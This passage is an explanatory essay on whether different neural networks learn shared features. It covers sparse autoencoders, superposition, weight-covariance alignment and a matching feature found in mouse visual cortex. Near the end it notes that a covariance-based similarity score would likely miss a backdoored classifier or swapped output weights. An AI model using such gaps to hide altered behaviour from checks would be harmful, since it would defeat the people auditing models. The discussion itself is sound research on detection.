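Photographs offer no exact formula to check against, so researchers have to look for matches between networks. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and colleagues compared vision networks with different architectures and training, including classifiers and image generators. They looked for neurons whose activations rose and fell together in the same parts of the same images, and found some that recurred in all the networks. These neurons are evidence for universality across architectures and tasks. But because the study searched for matches, it provides little evidence about how much of each network is shared. A strong correlation also doesn't fully rule out that two neurons detect different features that tend to appear together, such as fur and dogs.

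Many features don't have a neuron of their own. InceptionV1, for instance, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to write a layer's activations as

$$\phi(x) \approx b + \sum_j z_j(x)\,d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant and only a few of the strengths $z_j(x)$ differ from zero for any one picture. The directions $d_j$ form a dictionary, usually with more entries than the layer has neurons. Ideally, each entry is one feature.

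In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on several vision networks to recover what Mahner and colleagues describe as a shared set of directions. Joint training removes the need to match separate dictionaries afterwards, but it also pushes the autoencoder towards features that suit all the networks. The result therefore shows that a common dictionary can work, but doesn't show that each network would produce it on its own.

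The same network can yield different dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initialization. With about 131,000 entries in each dictionary, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. A difference between two networks' dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the networks themselves differ. As with weight covariances, researchers need to measure how well repeated dictionaries for the same network agree and use that as the ceiling for comparisons between networks.

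### Features in superposition

Networks may also look less alike than they are because they pack the same features into their neurons differently. A network can spread a feature over neurons that mainly detect something else, which Olah and colleagues named superposition. In one layer of InceptionV1, a single neuron detects cars. In the next, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

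*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) examines how superposition affects comparisons between networks. If each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in another represents an equal mixture of $n$ independent features, the best match between neurons in the two networks has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$. For three features, the correlation is 0.58, even if both networks contain exactly the same features.

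One test used small networks that had to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks of the same size, trained from different random starts, arranged their shared features so differently that almost no neuron had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. Comparing the entries of a sparse autoencoder instead of the neurons gave a much closer match for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, but a worse one for networks with 8, probably because the two networks had stored few of the same features. Longon and colleagues report similar gains in the deep layers of ImageNet networks and when they predicted human fMRI responses from a network's features instead of its neurons.

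Guth and Ménard's alignment avoids part of this problem, since a rotation can undo any difference that consists only of mixing the neurons. It can't change which features share a direction. Suppose two networks each store three features in two neurons, and each picture contains one feature:

| Feature | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Fur | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Wheels | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

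Curves are the opposite of fur in network A but of wheels in network B. Even after the best possible rotation, the two networks' activations have a cosine similarity of only about 0.75, but a dictionary with three entries would match their features perfectly.

If real networks differ in this way, Guth and Ménard's scores underestimate how much the networks share, especially in deep layers, which probably hold more features. Researchers could test this by multiplying a layer's weights by the dictionary directions to get a table of how strongly each neuron responds to each feature. They could then match the features between networks and compare the tables. The dictionaries' instability would also affect this test, so it would need the same ceiling from repeated runs.

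Superposition makes similar networks look different, but different networks can also be mistaken for similar ones because their outputs match. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some came from an open-ended search in which people chose the pictures they liked, and others were trained by stochastic gradient descent. The outputs were nearly identical, but the networks from the search were tidy, with one part for each aspect of the picture. In the networks trained by gradient descent, single concepts were split into disconnected pieces and unrelated concepts were tangled together. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation.

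Drawing one picture is very different from classifying a million, so it is unclear how far this applies to image classifiers. But all of Guth and Ménard's networks learned by stochastic gradient descent. If this method tends to fracture concepts, separately trained networks could fracture them in similar ways, and their weight covariances would still agree. An explanation of one network would then apply to the others, but the mechanism it described would be messy.

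### A feature that turned up in mice

Olah and colleagues thought the best evidence for universality would be a feature that researchers found first in artificial networks and only later in brains. They mentioned high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. These neurons, the subject of *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), respond when one side of their field of view has fine detail and the other is smooth, as often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Few people would have guessed that a network would learn such a feature.

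Zhiwei Ding, Dat Tran and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed ImageNet pictures to awake mice, recorded from thousands of V1 neurons and trained CNNs to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the CNNs to generate 20 pictures that looked as different as possible but should all drive it strongly. When they showed these pictures to the mice, the neurons responded at about 75% of the level for their single best picture, not far below the 85% or more the CNNs had predicted.

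For many neurons, one part of the pictures always contained the same pattern, and the other part could contain any piece of a particular texture. In about 77% of the neurons Ding and colleagues analysed, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern. They write that this "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and suggest that both help to find the boundaries of objects.

The match is still loose, because the mouse neurons also tolerate shifts of the texture, which is not part of the definition of a high-low frequency detector. The study did not compare them with individual neurons in an image classifier. It also used CNNs to generate the pictures, which could have favoured features that CNNs represent easily, though the mice's responses and checks with a different model make this bias less likely. The finding is good evidence that a feature can recur across brains and networks,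 but it doesn't show that similar weights produce it in both.

### Moving a dictionary between networks

If two networks have similar activations after a rotation, researchers could reuse a feature dictionary instead of building a new one. Substituting $\phi'(x) \approx A\phi(x)$ into the formula for a sparse autoencoder gives

$$\phi'(x) \approx Ab + \sum_j z_j(x)\,A d_j.$$

Each feature $d_j$ in the first network becomes $Ad_j$ in the second and keeps its label. The earlier alignment example used a rotation of about 53 degrees. That rotation takes a feature that occupies one channel in the first network, (1, 0), to (0.6, 0.8) in the second. The feature is now spread across two channels, so looking at any single neuron would not identify it.

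This procedure needs similar activations, not similar weights. What similar weights would add is information about how the next layer uses the features. If $C$ is the next layer's weight covariance and $n$ its number of neurons, then

$$n\,d_i^{\top}C\,d_j$$

is the sum, over all the neurons, of the weight on feature $i$ times the weight on feature $j$. A large positive value for wheels and car windows means that neurons excited by one tend to be excited by the other. If the covariances match after alignment, this value is the same in both networks. So a covariance can show which features a layer tends to combine, once a dictionary has given the features names. It can't show which neuron does the combining or what the network does with the result.

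Rare features are the most likely to be lost when features are transferred between networks. An alignment can explain 90% of the variance in the activations and still misplace a feature that accounts for 1%, because that feature may lie entirely in the 10% that the rotation fails to match. For interpretability, a rare feature may matter more than a common one. Researchers would therefore have to test each transferred feature in the second network, for example by showing it artificial curves at different angles or by removing the direction and checking whether the output changes as expected. This would take less time than finding the feature from scratch, but they would have to repeat it for every feature in every network.

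### Reading eigenvectors instead of neurons

The leading eigenvectors of the weight covariance are an attractive alternative to neurons as the unit of study. They are far fewer, they account for almost all of the network's accuracy in Guth and Ménard's test, and many recur across networks. To find out what an eigenvector represents, researchers could compute the weighted sum of activations along it for many pictures, then look at the pictures with the highest and lowest sums. They could also ask people to name a common theme, as Mahner and colleagues did for their dimensions of activations. In that study, the more universal dimensions were easier to interpret.

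Eigenvectors may be harder to interpret than Mahner and colleagues' dimensions, which could not take negative values. That restriction encourages each dimension to represent one recognisable thing. Eigenvectors don't have it, so the pictures at the two ends of an eigenvector may be unrelated. Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to one another, even though features need not be.

Suppose half of a layer's neurons read one feature, with weights of ±(1, 0), and half read another, with weights of ±(0.6, 0.8). The covariance is

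$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its leading eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.8, points along (2, 1), halfway between the two features. The other, with eigenvalue 0.2, points along (1, −2), the difference between the features. Both eigenvectors would recur in every network with these neurons, but neither is one of the features. A layer also can't have more eigenvectors than inputs, so eigenvectors can't list all the features of a layer in superposition.

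The eigenvectors may be more useful for narrowing the search. Researchers could look within the subspace the eigenvectors span for directions along which the weights don't follow a bell curve. In the example of curves and fur, the average fourth power of the weights is 2 along either channel but 1 along the diagonal, so researchers could use this measure to find the two features. For the Gaussian layer, it is 3 in every direction, so no direction stands out. Real networks probably have such directions for some tasks and not others, since Guth and colleagues found that a single Gaussian described the weights of their CIFAR-10 networks well but failed for ImageNet.

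### Looking for unusual networks

Guth and Ménard suggest that their score could identify networks with "different or unexpected properties", and mention adversarial training (training on pictures altered to fool the network) as something to investigate. The score is low between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones, so it can detect a drastic difference, but Guth and Ménard haven't tested it on subtler differences.

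A practical version would start with a few dozen normal networks of the same design. Researchers would measure how much their scores vary at each layer and flag any new network whose scores fall outside that range. Harmless differences, such as another learning rate or a longer training run, might also get a network flagged, so the reference networks would have to include them.

The score could also miss small but important changes, such as a backdoor, where someone has trained a network to give a wrong answer whenever a picture contains a certain mark. Suppose a normal layer has 50 equally strong learned directions and the backdoor adds one more of the same strength. The cosine between the two covariances is then $\sqrt{50/51}$, or about 0.99, and ordinary variation between networks would probably hide the difference. If the backdoor adds less variance than the shrinkage cut-off, the score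 won't detect it at all.

Some changes to a layer's weights, however large, don't affect their covariance. For example, swapping the weights of the "cat" and "dog" outputs makes the network label cats as dogs and dogs as cats, but the covariance of those weights doesn't change. A network with a normal score can therefore still behave abnormally. The method could help researchers decide which networks to examine first, but they would still need other tests for the rest.

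### What shared structure leaves out

Studying only what networks share would leave a large part of each network unexplained, since the dimensions specific to one network matter about as much to its similarity structure as the universal ones. Mahner and colleagues also found that universal and network-specific dimensions tend to carry different information. Among the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds of object. Among the least universal tenth, about 71% was between pictures of the same kind of object, which can differ in colour, texture or viewpoint.

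Differences between networks matter when one network fails where others succeed. If a classifier has learned to recognise boats by the colour of the water, and similar networks have not, the cause is something the networks don't share. A catalogue of universal features therefore wouldn't contain it, though it would help researchers rule out the usual explanations.

The network-specific part may also be less chaotic than it looks. Mahner and colleagues point out that their method can't recover features in superposition, so some of the dimensions that people couldn't interpret could be mixtures of ordinary features that each network combines differently, as in Longon and colleagues' small networks. Repeating the comparison with sparse autoencoders would show how many of these dimensions break down into features shared with other networks.
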